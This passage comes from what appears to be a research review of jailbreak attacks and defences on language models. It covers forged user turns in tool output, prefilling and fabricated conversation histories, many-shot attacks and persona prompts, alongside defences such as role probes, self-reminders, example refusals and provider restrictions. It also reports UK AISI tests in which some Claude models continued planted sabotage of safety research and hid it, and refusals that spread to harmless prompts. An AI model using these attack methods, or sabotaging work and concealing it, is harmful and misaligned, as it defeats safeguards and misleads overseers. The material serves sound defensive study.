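Attacks that combine both cues still work on recent models. In a set of simulated office and household tasks, false user turns hidden in tool output succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). These were ordinary tasks, such as forwarding an email, that a real user could have requested. Passing as the user gives an attacker only a user's authority, which someone attempting a jailbreak already has. The results show that current models still misidentify who is speaking,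 but they don't show that the models would then give harmful answers.

Ye and colleagues think that newer closed models resist forged reasoning because they have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. That is still a judgement of style, so these models aren't necessarily better at tracking where text came from, and a better imitation might fool them. The researchers also worry that a model trained this way will trust its real reasoning less, which would make that reasoning a poorer guide to what the model will do.

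### Comparing the apparent speaker with the real one

Role confusion is easier to check for than most jailbreaks because the software always has a record of who sent each message. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had written each part. Its wrong answers reliably identified successful attacks until the attacker added an instruction to answer correctly if asked. Gemma 4 31B then attributed almost all of the false turns correctly when questioned, but the attack still worked.

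A role probe avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on fake conversations made of random tokens that contained no attacks. If the probe indicates that the model is processing part of a tool's output as a user's message, the software can flag that part. The probe separated successful attacks from clean conversations almost perfectly and did better than probes trained on examples of attacks.

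*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) rebuilt Ye and colleagues' probes for a Qwen and a Gemma model and got weaker results, with scores between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It used a different measure, how much the text looked like a system message, and describes the test as exploratory.

Edelman and colleagues built their detector for tool output and didn't test it on reasoning forged in a user's message, though the same comparison should be possible there. The detector would not catch a persona prompt, because the user really did write it.

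## How commercial services limit writing in the model's voice

Companies that run models on their own servers decide what customers can write in the assistant's turns. Anthropic's published documentation shows how its rules have changed since 2024.

### From recommended technique to error message

Anthropic used to encourage prefilling. Its guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recommended it for skipping introductions, getting answers in a data format and keeping Claude in character during role-play. According to the guide, which is a developer's advice rather than an experiment, prefilling just the character's name could help Claude stay in character even in long conversations, especially if the system message also described the role.

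By October 2025, Anthropic did not allow prefills when Claude reasoned before answering. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, new models return an error for any request that ends with a partly written assistant message. Older models still accept prefills, presumably including Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic still lists as current.

Anthropic announced the change in one sentence of its *Claude Platform release notes*, without giving a reason. Its *Prompting best practices* comes closest to explaining the decision, saying that models now follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. This explains why customers could manage without prefilling, but not why Anthropic wanted to remove it. The guide lists getting around unnecessary refusals among the old uses of prefilling, and says that Claude now refuses more appropriately.

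Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 discusses the change in its account of safety testing, again without giving a reason. It describes prefilling an unfinished turn as more powerful than inserting a finished one. Anthropic let the model that audits Claude keep this ability, but told the scoring model that bad behaviour after such a prefill offers no opportunity for real-world misuse. So safety was probably part of the motive, though Anthropic hasn't said so.

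The ban applies only to the end of the conversation, so customers can still fabricate a history by inserting finished assistant messages earlier on. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' false conversations still sometimes worked on Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released ten weeks after the ban. But the attacker can no longer choose the first words of the answer, where safety training has most effect.

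The ban has also inconvenienced people with ordinary uses for prefilling. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax complains that Anthropic gave no notice and that prefills scattered through a large program take time to replace. The developer's workaround turns each prefill into a system instruction to begin the answer with those words, but the model can refuse an instruction, unlike a prefill. The ban can also break software that wasn't designed to use prefilling. *Bug*, a report on Google's developer forum, describes coding sessions that crashed partway through with the new error, apparently because the software had left an assistant message at the end of the history.

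### Trend Micro's test of prefills on commercial services

OpenAI has been more open about its reasons for blocking prefills. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, quotes an OpenAI engineer who told customers that prefilling was so effective that "it gets around some of our policy/safety training". In *Sockpuppeting*, published in April 2026, Do found that whether prefills were accepted depended on the service as well as the model. OpenAI's own interface blocked them, but Microsoft's Azure accepted them for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Google's cloud service accepted them for Gemini 2.5 Flash and rejected them for Claude Opus 4.6. Common programs for running open-weight models accepted them by default.

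Do tried 14 kinds of attack on each model, with two goals: getting it to write malicious code and getting it to reveal its system message. These are the success rates:

| Model | Where it ran | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google's cloud | 15.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Google's cloud | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Trend Micro's servers | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Trend Micro's servers | 3.1 |
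| GPT-4o | Azure | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | Trend Micro's servers | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Azure | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Google's cloud | Prefill rejected |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Amazon's cloud | Prefill rejected |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Amazon's cloud | Prefill rejected |

These rates are far below those in the studies of open-weight models, mainly because Do counted differently. The table gives the share of all attempts that worked, including those with weak prefills. Struppek and colleagues counted the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked. If exactly one of the 14 attacks worked on each request, the model would score 7% by Do's method and 100% by theirs. The goals also differ, and revealing a system message is much less dangerous than helping with a weapon. One of the successes Do prints is a textbook demonstration of a security flaw that only opens a pop-up message.

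Do's results don't include the same requests without a prefill, so the model may have answered some of them without any attack. Most successes came from attacks that first told the model to play an unrestricted assistant or enter a special mode, then added an invented agreement and finally a prefill. The rates therefore measure the combined effect of the persona prompt, false history and prefill. This combination seems to have worked better than a prefill alone, much as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' personas strengthened other attacks.

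Another possible cause of the low rates for the two GPT models is how Azure handled the prefill. Do notes that Azure accepted it but that the models might backtrack. If Azure's software closed the inserted message and opened a new assistant turn, GPT-4o received a false earlier message rather than a true prefill and had another chance to refuse. It is unclear from Do's description whether this happened.

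A security vendor published this test alongside an advertisement for the product that ran it, and the write-up is careless in places. Fourteen attacks with 30 prompts for each of two goals would make 840 attempts per model, but Do reports 420. The text mentions 11 models, but the table lists ten. Do also presents Qwen3-32B as a base model to show that safety training helps, although it is the chat model that Lu and colleagues studied. The test is good evidence that several commercial services still accepted prefills in April 2026, but it is not a reliable measure of how vulnerable each model was.

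A model's vulnerability to prefilling can depend heavily on the service that hosts it. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B were immune on Amazon's cloud, which rejected every prefill, but both were highly vulnerable when Struppek and colleagues tested them without such a rule.

### What preserved thinking checks

Fabricated histories are harder to block than prefills, because customers must send earlier assistant messages back to continue a conversation. Since September 2026, Anthropic has checked part of this history on its newest models. Claude's reasoning reaches the customer as an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer's software returns with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the service checks whether anything before the block (the system message, the available tools and all earlier messages) has changed since Claude produced the block. If so, the service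 returns an error or, if the customer has chosen this option, drops the block and lets Claude answer without it.

The check began with Claude Fable 5.1, for accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026. It also covers new accounts on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic says the check is meant to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. A user who changed the conversation before a block could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning, which is valuable training material. Anthropic does not present the check as a defence against jailbreaks, and mentions misuse only to warn that a copied model may have Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

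The check would still interfere with some attacks that use false histories. Tang and colleagues' GRAF attack edits a real conversation as it proceeds, so any reasoning after an edit would no longer match the conversation before it. Replacing the system message with a persona prompt after several turns would cause the same mismatch.

Even then, the attacker loses only the reasoning, because the edited messages still reach the model if the service drops the reasoning blocks or the caller leaves them out. Anthropic tells customers who delete private data from a conversation to delete the later reasoning too. Losing the reasoning might help an attacker if it contained doubts about the request.

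Entirely invented histories, such as Russinovich and Salem's single false exchange and Meng and colleagues' longer ones, contain no reasoning blocks, so the service has nothing to compare. False turns after the last block should also pass, because Anthropic lets customers add a turn from another company's model at the end of a conversation without invalidating Claude's earlier reasoning. Crescendo should be unaffected too, because its users changed nothing before the earlier answers when they reworded a message after a refusal.

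A service could extend the check to Claude's visible answers and reject any that Claude hadn't written. That would stop most false histories sent as separate turns, but it would also stop customers from supplying invented exchanges as examples or continuing a conversation that began with another model. The current rule already causes trouble for programs that summarise old messages, insert reminders into earlier turns or change the model's tools partway through. Anthropic offers alternatives for all three and warns that dropping reasoning can make answers considerably longer, and so more expensive.

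Preventing customers from switching off Claude's reasoning may do more to protect it from false histories. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, customers can no longer switch off that model's reasoning, and the same is true of Fable 5.1. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, switching reasoning off made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS was also much easier to attack when its reasoning stage was empty. However, Claude may still skip reasoning on requests it finds easy, and nobody seems to have published a test of false histories with and without reasoning.

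### Transcripts in which the model has already misbehaved

Customers can still supply false turns, so Claude's behaviour after them matters. In its audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model insert complete harmful turns in Claude's voice and then continue the conversation. A scoring model graded the behaviour that followed. Opus 4.6 did slightly better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, although it improved on most other measures of alignment.

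Neither result shows how often the model went along with its supposed past. Anthropic averages scores over about 2,400 conversations on all subjects, so a model that misbehaves rarely but severely can get the same average as one that often misbehaves in minor ways.

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives actual rates. The institute tested four Claude models in the role of research agents inside an AI company. A separate model first wrote realistic records of an agent sabotaging safety research, including the agent's reasoning. The researchers cut these records off at various points and presented them to each Claude model as its own work so far. Language models graded how each Claude model continued, and people reviewed the grades.

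| Model | Actively continued the sabotage (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 |

None of the four models sabotaged research without such a false history, so the history did affect the three that continued the sabotage, though they did so in only a small fraction of cases. On G.'s formula, a history that contained both bad actions and the reasons for them would be strong evidence for a malicious character, yet these models nearly always declined to continue as that character. Declining wasn't necessarily good behaviour, since a model could stop the sabotage without reporting it.

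When Mythos Preview did continue, it often kept up the deception as well. In 65% of the cases where the history included reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning didn't match the work it presented, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why. Mythos Preview may take on more of the saboteur's character on the rare occasions when it takes on any, or it may just be better at finishing a plan it finds in its context.

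These rates aren't comparable with jailbreak success rates, because the models had an ordinary research task to return to and no user was asking for anything harmful. When the researchers asked, all four models could also reliably tell the test scenarios from real use, so they may have behaved better than they otherwise would. The situation can arise without an attacker, since an agent in a company that uses several models may take over a task that another model has already started to sabotage.

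## Example refusals and warnings placed in the prompt

A company that runs a model can also add its own text to every prompt. Counter-seeding uses this text to re-establish the safe assistant, much as an attacker uses text to establish a different character. The added text may be a one-sentence warning or an invented exchange in which the assistant refuses a request. The company can put it before the user's words, after them, or both. This method requires no training and usually little extra computation.

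### Reminders and priorities

*Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) tests a defense that puts one short reminder before the user's message and another after it, telling the model to be responsible and avoid harmful or misleading content. The test combined 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website with ten harmful requests. All but one of the jailbreak prompts introduced a character exempt from the usual rules, so this was mostly a test against persona prompts. The reminders cut the attack success rate from 67.2% to 19.3% on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and from 20.0% to 4.7% on GPT-4. On Vicuna the rate fell only from 86.7% to 69.6%.

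Vicuna's training put little emphasis on safety, and Xie and colleagues suggest that a reminder helps only if the model already has values to be reminded of. The reminders were also less effective against invented replies. In a separate test, where the attacker wanted private email addresses, a jailbreak prompt succeeded 62.6% of the time without the reminders and 21.0% with them. When the attacker added an invented reply in which ChatGPT accepted its new role, the rates rose to 93.2% and 80.0%.

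Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, argued that a reminder about safety doesn't tell the model what to do when safety conflicts with helpfulness. Their prompt tells the model to put safety first and gives two examples, a harmless question with an answer and a harmful one with a refusal. In both, the assistant first writes a short note on whether the request is acceptable. They tested 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions each. These are some of the success rates on ChatGPT, in percent:

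| Attack | No defence | Self-reminder | Goal prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One role | 93.8 | 37.5 | 2.5 |
| Several roles | 87.1 | 65.7 | 5.0 |
| Claimed special mode | 75.0 | 27.5 | 1.7 |
| All attacks | 66.4 | 28.1 | 3.6 |

Prompts with several roles usually ask for one answer from a good character and another from a bad one. The self-reminder worked much less well against these prompts, perhaps because a responsible assistant can give the first answer and still let the bad character give the second. Goal prioritisation rules out harmful content from any character.

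It also cut the rate from 68.2% to 19.2% on the largest Vicuna model, but only from 57.8% to 35.0% on the smallest. A model with little safety training can evidently refuse if the prompt is explicit enough and the model follows instructions well. A lack of values is therefore at most part of the reason that reminders did so little for Vicuna.

### Refusals before the conversation

In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) used only examples, placing one or two harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, at the start of the conversation. One of the attacks they tested was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until it works. Two example refusals cut PAIR's success rate from 20% to 2% on GPT-4 and from 26% to 2% on Llama-2-7B, but only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna.

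They also tested the refusals against prompts containing harmful examples. These are the success rates on Vicuna, in percent:

| Refusals at the start | 1 harmful example | 5 harmful examples | 10 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 45 | 87 |
| One | 2 | 38 | 59 |
| Two | 1 | 36 | 56 |

Wei and colleagues explain both the attack and the defence by treating the model as a mixture of two ways of answering:

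P = λ·P_harmful + (1 − λ)·P_safe

Safety training makes the weight λ small, and each harmful example in the prompt shifts weight back towards the harmful part. To bring the model within ε of fully harmful behaviour, it is enough to supply k harmful examples, where

k ≥ (1/Δ)·(ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

Δ measures how clearly each example distinguishes the two parts. For refusals, 1 − λ replaces λ. With invented values of λ = 1/10,000, ε = 0.01 and Δ = 1, an attacker needs 15 harmful examples but a defender needs only six refusals, because the model initially gives the harmless part far more weight.

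Like Zhang, Mistry and colleagues' theory, this is close to G.'s formula. It implies that a refusal anywhere in the prompt should cancel roughly one harmful example. The results for Vicuna roughly fit this prediction. With two refusals, ten harmful examples worked about as well as six would have without any.

On this theory, a few refusals should do little to counter hundreds of harmful examples. Anil and colleagues put 20 refusals before a many-shot prompt with 205 examples, and the attack's success rate on Claude 2.0 fell only from 61% to 54%.

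A written warning cut the attack's success rate to 2%. A paragraph before the prompt warned Claude that the coming question might be a trick or might be harmless, and a line at the end reminded it to answer only if this didn't conflict with its principles. The rate stayed low at every length from 8 examples to 205. The warning didn't list what to refuse, so Claude could evidently still apply its own principles after 205 examples of an assistant who ignored them. But the warning differed from the example refusals in position as well as content, because all the refusals came before the attack and part of the warning came after it.

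### One refusal after the request

Wei and colleagues had suggested that safe examples could also go after the conversation. SafeEnd, the defence in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, does this with a single invented exchange in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant refuses in two short sentences. The defender uses the same exchange for every model and request.

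The SafeEnd team tested many-shot jailbreaking, Ma and colleagues' stronger version of it, Crescendo, and X-Teaming, an automated attack that adapts over several turns. Averaged over these attacks and two sets of requests, the success rate fell from 76.7% to 2.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 1.9% on Qwen2.5-7B. (The individual results for Llama actually average 2.3%.) These are the rates on HarmBench requests, in percent, without the defence and with it:

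| Model | Many-shot, 32 examples | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 → 4.2 | 77.0 → 0.0 | 60.0 → 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 → 3.5 | 48.8 → 0.0 | 42.0 → 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 → 4.5 | 46.0 → 0.0 | 89.3 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 → 4.2 | 57.0 → 0.0 | 36.4 → 0.0 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro already resisted the many-shot attack about 90% of the time, so SafeEnd added only about six points against it. Most of SafeEnd's benefit on these models was against the multi-turn attacks.

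In a separate test of SafeEnd on four models, including DeepSeek-V3, the attack's success rate stayed at about 4% or less as the number of harmful examples in the prompt rose from 32 to 256. SafeEnd also caused few unnecessary refusals. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama refused 9.2% with SafeEnd and 9.0% without it. MUSE, a defence that retrains the model, raised this to 28.0%. Llama's average score on seven ability benchmarks fell from 33.9 to 33.6 with SafeEnd and to 32.1 with MUSE. SafeEnd's extra exchange added about 0.05 seconds to each answer.

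The exact figures need some caution. Qwen's undefended rate at 32 examples is 39.5% in the main results but 22.0% in the test of longer prompts, where it rose to 39.5% at 256 examples. The paper also compares SafeEnd with a method it calls goal prioritisation, which reached 52.0% on Llama's many-shot test. It describes that method as generating and ranking five answers, which isn't what Zhang, Yang and colleagues proposed, so the result is a poor guide to how their method would do.

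### Do examples act like a temporary fine-tuning?

The team designed SafeEnd around a theory of why many-shot jailbreaking works. To develop the theory, they first ran harmful and harmless prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and used principal component analysis to find a plane in which the two kinds of prompt fell into different regions. They then placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before the same harmful query and recorded the activations at its last token. With one example, the activations were in the harmful region. They moved steadily towards the harmless region as the team added examples, and with 16 they were entirely on the harmless side.

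A willing villain would presumably still recognise a harmful request as harmful, so the drift seems better explained by the model no longer representing the request as harmful than by its taking on a bad character. Tang and colleagues saw a smaller shift of the same kind in long conversations. However, the activations at the last token also reflect what the model is about to write, so the plane may partly separate requests it is about to refuse from requests it is about to answer. The team reports no similar measurement with harmless examples. Kim and colleagues found that harmless examples can also weaken refusals, so some of the drift might come from length alone.

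The paper's explanation is that the examples act like a temporary fine-tuning on harmful data. If someone really trained the model on N harmful answers, each one would adjust the weights to make that answer more likely. Examples in a prompt leave the weights alone, but earlier research showed how to rewrite the effect of context on part of a network as a small change to that part's weights. The paper treats this change as if it were a training step and estimates how far the step would move Z(x), the activations for a query x:

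ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) · Σᵢ ∇Z(x) · ∇L(example i)

L is the training loss, which is low when the model gives the example's harmful answer a high probability. Each ∇ describes how a quantity changes with the weights, and η is the size of the step. The formula keeps just the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, which is reasonable only if the step is small.

The experiment establishes the drift in two models, and the method of rewriting context as a weight change comes from earlier work, but the link between them is an assumption. The formula calculates the effect of a training step, so it can't show that the examples produce such a step. The paper calls this a proof, but its limitations section calls it an approximation. A direct test would be to fine-tune the model on the same examples and check whether the query's activations move in the same direction.

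The formula also fits the results rather badly. It averages over the examples, so 16 of them should move the query no further than one typical example, unless η grows with the number of examples. To explain how one refusal can outweigh so many harmful examples, the paper proposes that refusals produce an unusually large and concentrated update, but it doesn't measure this.

The claim that SafeEnd moves the query's activations back towards the harmful region has a more basic problem. In models such as Llama, each token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so an exchange added after the query can't change the query's activations. It can only change the activations of the text that follows, including the answer.

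### The latest text or a restored Assistant

The team also moved the refusal to different places in Llama-3.1-8B's prompt. The table gives the attack success rate in percent:

| Attack and requests | No refusal added | Refusal at the start | Refusal in the middle | Refusal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot, HarmBench | 63.5 | 58.0 | 42.5 | 4.2 |
| Many-shot, AdvBench | 74.8 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 4.5 |
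| Crescendo, HarmBench | 77.0 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 0.0 |
| Crescendo, AdvBench | 86.2 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 0.0 |

At the start of the prompt, the refusal had little more effect than the 20 refusals in Anil and colleagues' test, but at the end the same words stopped almost every attack. Neither G.'s formula nor Wei and colleagues' theory predicts this, because both add up the evidence without regard to order. The fine-tuning formula doesn't predict it either, because it is also a sum. One could assume that later steps partly overwrite earlier ones, but then the recency of the text explains the result, and the comparison with training adds little.

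Other experiments also found that recent text has a strong influence. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, a short harmful fragment could outweigh a long refusal. The latest user message was a good predictor of a model's position on the Assistant Axis. Models began refusing again partway through a harmful answer when software inserted the markers of a new turn.

But SafeEnd hardly increased refusals of harmless questions, even those that sounded like harmful requests, which suggests that the model wasn't simply repeating the last thing in its context. The recent refusal seems to make the model use its own judgement again, which is close to restoring the Assistant. This is the study's best evidence for that explanation, although a revived habit of refusing harmful requests would produce the same results without any change of character.

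Anil and colleagues' insult task could help show whether an example refusal brings back the Assistant's manner or only its refusals, because the task's questions contain nothing to refuse. If a refusal about security checks also stopped the insults, it would have brought back the manner too. It would also be useful to test a friendly answer to a harmless question in place of the refusal. Kwon found that almost any large disturbance at the start of an answer could restore refusal, so simply adding a new exchange between the request and the answer might have the same effect.

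Xie and colleagues found that a reminder before the user's message worked better than one after it, and that using both worked best. They suggest that models learn in training to look for their role at the beginning of a prompt. Most of the jailbreaks they tested described a character in a few hundred words, without a long run of examples. An opening reminder may work well against such a description but lose its influence when many compliant answers follow it.

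### Attackers who know about the defence

None of the attacks in the SafeEnd tests was designed to get around the added refusal. Crescendo and X-Teaming adapt to the model's replies, but they don't plan for a known defence, and the paper leaves attacks that do to future work. This is a serious gap, because the added exchange never changes and the paper prints it in full. Ma and colleagues' attack grew stronger when its examples included refusals that the assistant then corrected, so models can evidently learn from context to disregard a refusal. The SafeEnd team's description of that attack mentions the praise and the choice of topics but not the corrected refusals.

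Researchers tested the earlier defences more thoroughly against attempts to override them. Xie and colleagues tried two prompts that told ChatGPT to ignore any instructions outside the user's message, and the self-reminder generally remained effective. Four similar prompts raised the attack success rate against goal prioritisation from 3.6% to 7.8%. An automated search was much more effective than these handwritten prompts. Wei and colleagues used the model's weights to search for attack strings that would work when the prompt contained two example refusals. The attacks succeeded on 75% of requests to Vicuna, compared with 95% without the refusals, and on 20% of requests to Llama-2, compared with 38%.

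A reminder can also fail against an attack its writers did not anticipate. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in gaps throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. The attacker takes another model's harmful answer, blanks out the explicitly harmful parts, and gives the remaining outline to the target model to fill in. With a self-reminder in place, the attack still succeeded on 69.5% to 72.0% of HarmBench requests, and on another set of requests the reminder made the attack more successful on all three models. Like a prefill, the outline commits the model to part of an answer, and a general reminder to be responsible leaves that part in place.

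### Warnings in use and their side effects

In Anthropic's April 2024 announcement of the many-shot study, Anil and colleagues wrote that the company had already put some defences in place. They reported the most success with classifying and modifying prompts before the model receives them. They didn't say whether the warning from the experiment was among the defences in use, and they were still studying how much such methods reduce the model's usefulness. A classifier would let a service add the warning only to suspicious prompts, so most users would never encounter it.

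Adding text to every prompt can make a model's ordinary answers worse. With the self-reminder, ChatGPT did about as well as before on most of 12 language tasks. But its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 72.9% to 69.0%, apparently because it chose the cautious answer "neutral" more often. It also padded some replies with statements about its responsibilities as an AI.

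Goal prioritisation had a larger effect, especially on small models. On 80 ordinary questions, a judge model preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 96.3% of the time without the defence and 87.5% with it. For the smallest Vicuna, the figure fell from 72.5% to 50.0%. Shorter answers may partly explain these drops.

These tests don't cover reminders that a service inserts repeatedly during a long conversation. Repetition could counter the influence of recent text, but it might also interrupt harmless role-play that the user requested. SafeEnd's tests of long inputs used questions about documents, so they wouldn't have detected such interruptions.

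## Whether an established character lasts and spreads

Most jailbreak studies stop at the first harmful answer, which makes it hard to tell whether the model has adopted a character or copied a pattern. Unlike a copied pattern, which should stay with its topic, a character should also appear in later turns and in answers to unrelated questions. Few experiments have tested for either, but a widely discussed blog post from March 2023 made a bold prediction about both.

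### The Waluigi effect

Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect Mega Post* (2023) borrows its name from a Nintendo hero, Luigi, and his crooked counterpart. It proposes that training a model to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit. One reason is that rules often appear in text alongside people breaking them. Another is that fiction tends to pair a hero with a villain who has the reverse traits. Nardo also gives an argument about information:

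K(waluigi | luigi) ≪ K(waluigi)

K is the length of the shortest full description of a character. Most of that description defines traits such as politeness and honesty. Once a model has a character with these traits, reversing them takes very little extra information.

Nardo then conjectured that the shift goes mostly one way, because "Polite people are always polite; rude people are sometimes rude and sometimes polite." A rude answer rules out the polite character, but a polite answer could come from a rude character who is pretending. Nardo's evidence was a set of published conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and never became friendly again. If the conjecture is right, a model that has given one harmful answer should keep giving harmful answers on any subject.

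Nardo also argued that any long enough conversation would eventually turn bad, but commenters on the post found a mistake in this. Suppose the good character always answers politely, the bad one does so half the time, and the two are equally likely at the start. After n polite answers, the odds are 2ⁿ to 1 in favour of the good character. Bad behaviour becomes less likely with each polite answer, and the chance that it appears at all stays below 50%, however long the conversation lasts.

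Another commenter replied that a model can read only a limited amount of text. If its context held ten answers, the probability of the bad character would never fall below 1 in 1,025, so a switch would come eventually, but only after about 2,000 answers on average. With room for 100 answers, the wait would be astronomically long. Nardo conceded that the shifts "aren't inevitable".

Another objection was that stories also contain good characters who pretend to be bad. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a reply on the same forum, questions whether training for a simple trait makes its opposite easier to elicit if the training text already contains both. One commenter expected the effect to fade as models trained on more dialogues in which an assistant recovers from small lapses. Another had tried Nardo's jailbreak on ChatGPT and got one harmful answer before the well-behaved assistant returned.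 That test was informal, but Lu and colleagues later found much the same with Qwen's information broker, and they describe the Assistant, not its opposite, as the attractor. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) has since formalized the Waluigi effect mathematically by treating a trained model as a combination of personas.

### After the first harmful answer

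In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested what a model does after it has complied. They attacked 15 models from 2023 and 2024 with the 320 requests in HarmBench, using four automated attacks that included PAIR and AutoDAN. They left the attack and the model's answer in the context, then sent a second message with no attack in it. This message was either a different harmful request, drawn at random (ten for each opening), or one of 11 general follow-ups, such as a request for more detail. They sent the general follow-ups only when the first attack had worked.

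On average, the attacks worked on 38% to 46% of first requests. The unrelated second requests then got harmful answers 20% to 29% of the time, and the related follow-ups 53% to 65% of the time. (The paper's text gives 30% to 40% for the follow-ups, which doesn't match its own results.)

The 20% to 29% mixes conversations in which the first attack worked with those in which it failed. Yang and colleagues report the rate after a failure but not the rate after a success, which follows from their other figures:

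rate after success = (overall rate − share of first attacks that failed × rate after failure) / share of first attacks that worked

For Llama 3 8B under the PAIR attack, this gives (9.94 − 0.8875 × 6.73) / 0.1125, or about 35%. These are the rates of harmful answers for PAIR, in percent, with the middle column calculated in this way:

| Model | Unrelated request after a failed attack | Unrelated request after a successful attack | Related follow-up after a successful attack |
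|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.1 | 20 | 23.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.7 | 35 | 33.3 |
| Vicuna 13B | 7.9 | 24 | 70.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.4 | 56 | 71.4 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.1 | 84 | 71.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 7.8 | 52 | 17.7 |
| Average of all 15 models | 10.7 | 36 | 56.1 |

A model that had just complied was therefore about three times as likely to comply with an unrelated request as one that hadn't. The researchers chose the second request at random, so its difficulty can't explain the difference, and some effect does spread beyond the original topic. But on average the models still gave no harmful answer to about two-thirds of the unrelated requests, so the effect was much weaker than the permanent switch that Nardo predicted.

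It is less clear that the model's own harmful answer causes the spread. A successful attack prompt is still in the context on the second turn and may also work on the next request. A failed attack usually leaves a refusal in the context, which could lower the rate after failed attacks. Lu and colleagues' second-turn experiment had a similar problem, since the instruction to play the character was still in the context. The missing control is the second request with no attack before it. Some of these models, especially Zephyr, might have answered many of the requests anyway.

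The comparison between related and unrelated requests is also not well controlled. Models complied more often with related requests, as we would expect if they were copying a pattern, but some of those requests were very mild (one asks how a budget cut would affect the first step) and a different judge scored them. Claude 3 Sonnet complied more often with unrelated requests, though that result is based on only 22 successful first attacks.

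Yang and colleagues describe a "free lunch" for attackers, because 9% to 12% of all the requests failed to get a harmful answer when the attack used them as openings but got one when they came second. However, each request came second about ten times on average and was used as an opening only once, so the extra tries could account for much of the gain.

Some conversations with two Llama 2 models continued to a fifth turn. Models that had answered a second request answered 67% to 80% of those in the third, fourth and fifth turns. These conversations had already gone wrong twice, so they probably contained unusually effective attack prompts, which could explain the high rates without a lasting change in the models. The paper's labels leave it unclear whether the later requests were related to the first.

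*Automating Deception* (2025) tests requests with and without the earlier turns, but its conversations build up to a harmful request instead of starting with one. For requests about illegal activities, the attack success rate on GPT-4o mini was 0.70% without the history and 33.50% with it. For offensive content, the history made GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini less likely to comply. If the history had established a bad character, compliance should have risen for both kinds of request. The paper's explanation is that the model takes the last request for a legitimate part of, for example, an academic discussion. That explanation doesn't require a bad character.

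Compliance can keep growing in much longer conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) had a simulated user press models for harmful help. Nearly all answers were safe at the start, about 45% were safe by the eleventh turn, and the share kept falling in conversations that ran to turn 101. The user never stopped pressing, so we can't tell how much of the decline would have remained if the user had changed the subject.

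Refusal can also persist. *The Violation State* (2026) found that after GPT-5.1 had legitimately refused a request in ChatGPT, the refusal affected its responses to unrelated harmless prompts later in the same conversation. This counts against a theory in which only bad behaviour persists. But the researchers tested one model by hand through its public website, so the cause might be ChatGPT's surrounding software rather than the model.

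### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

In emergent misalignment, narrow bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. The best-known case is the models that became malicious after training on insecure code. Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that examples in a prompt can cause this without any training. They attribute it to a conflict between safety and following the context. As in Anil and colleagues' insult task, the final question is harmless, so there is nothing to refuse.

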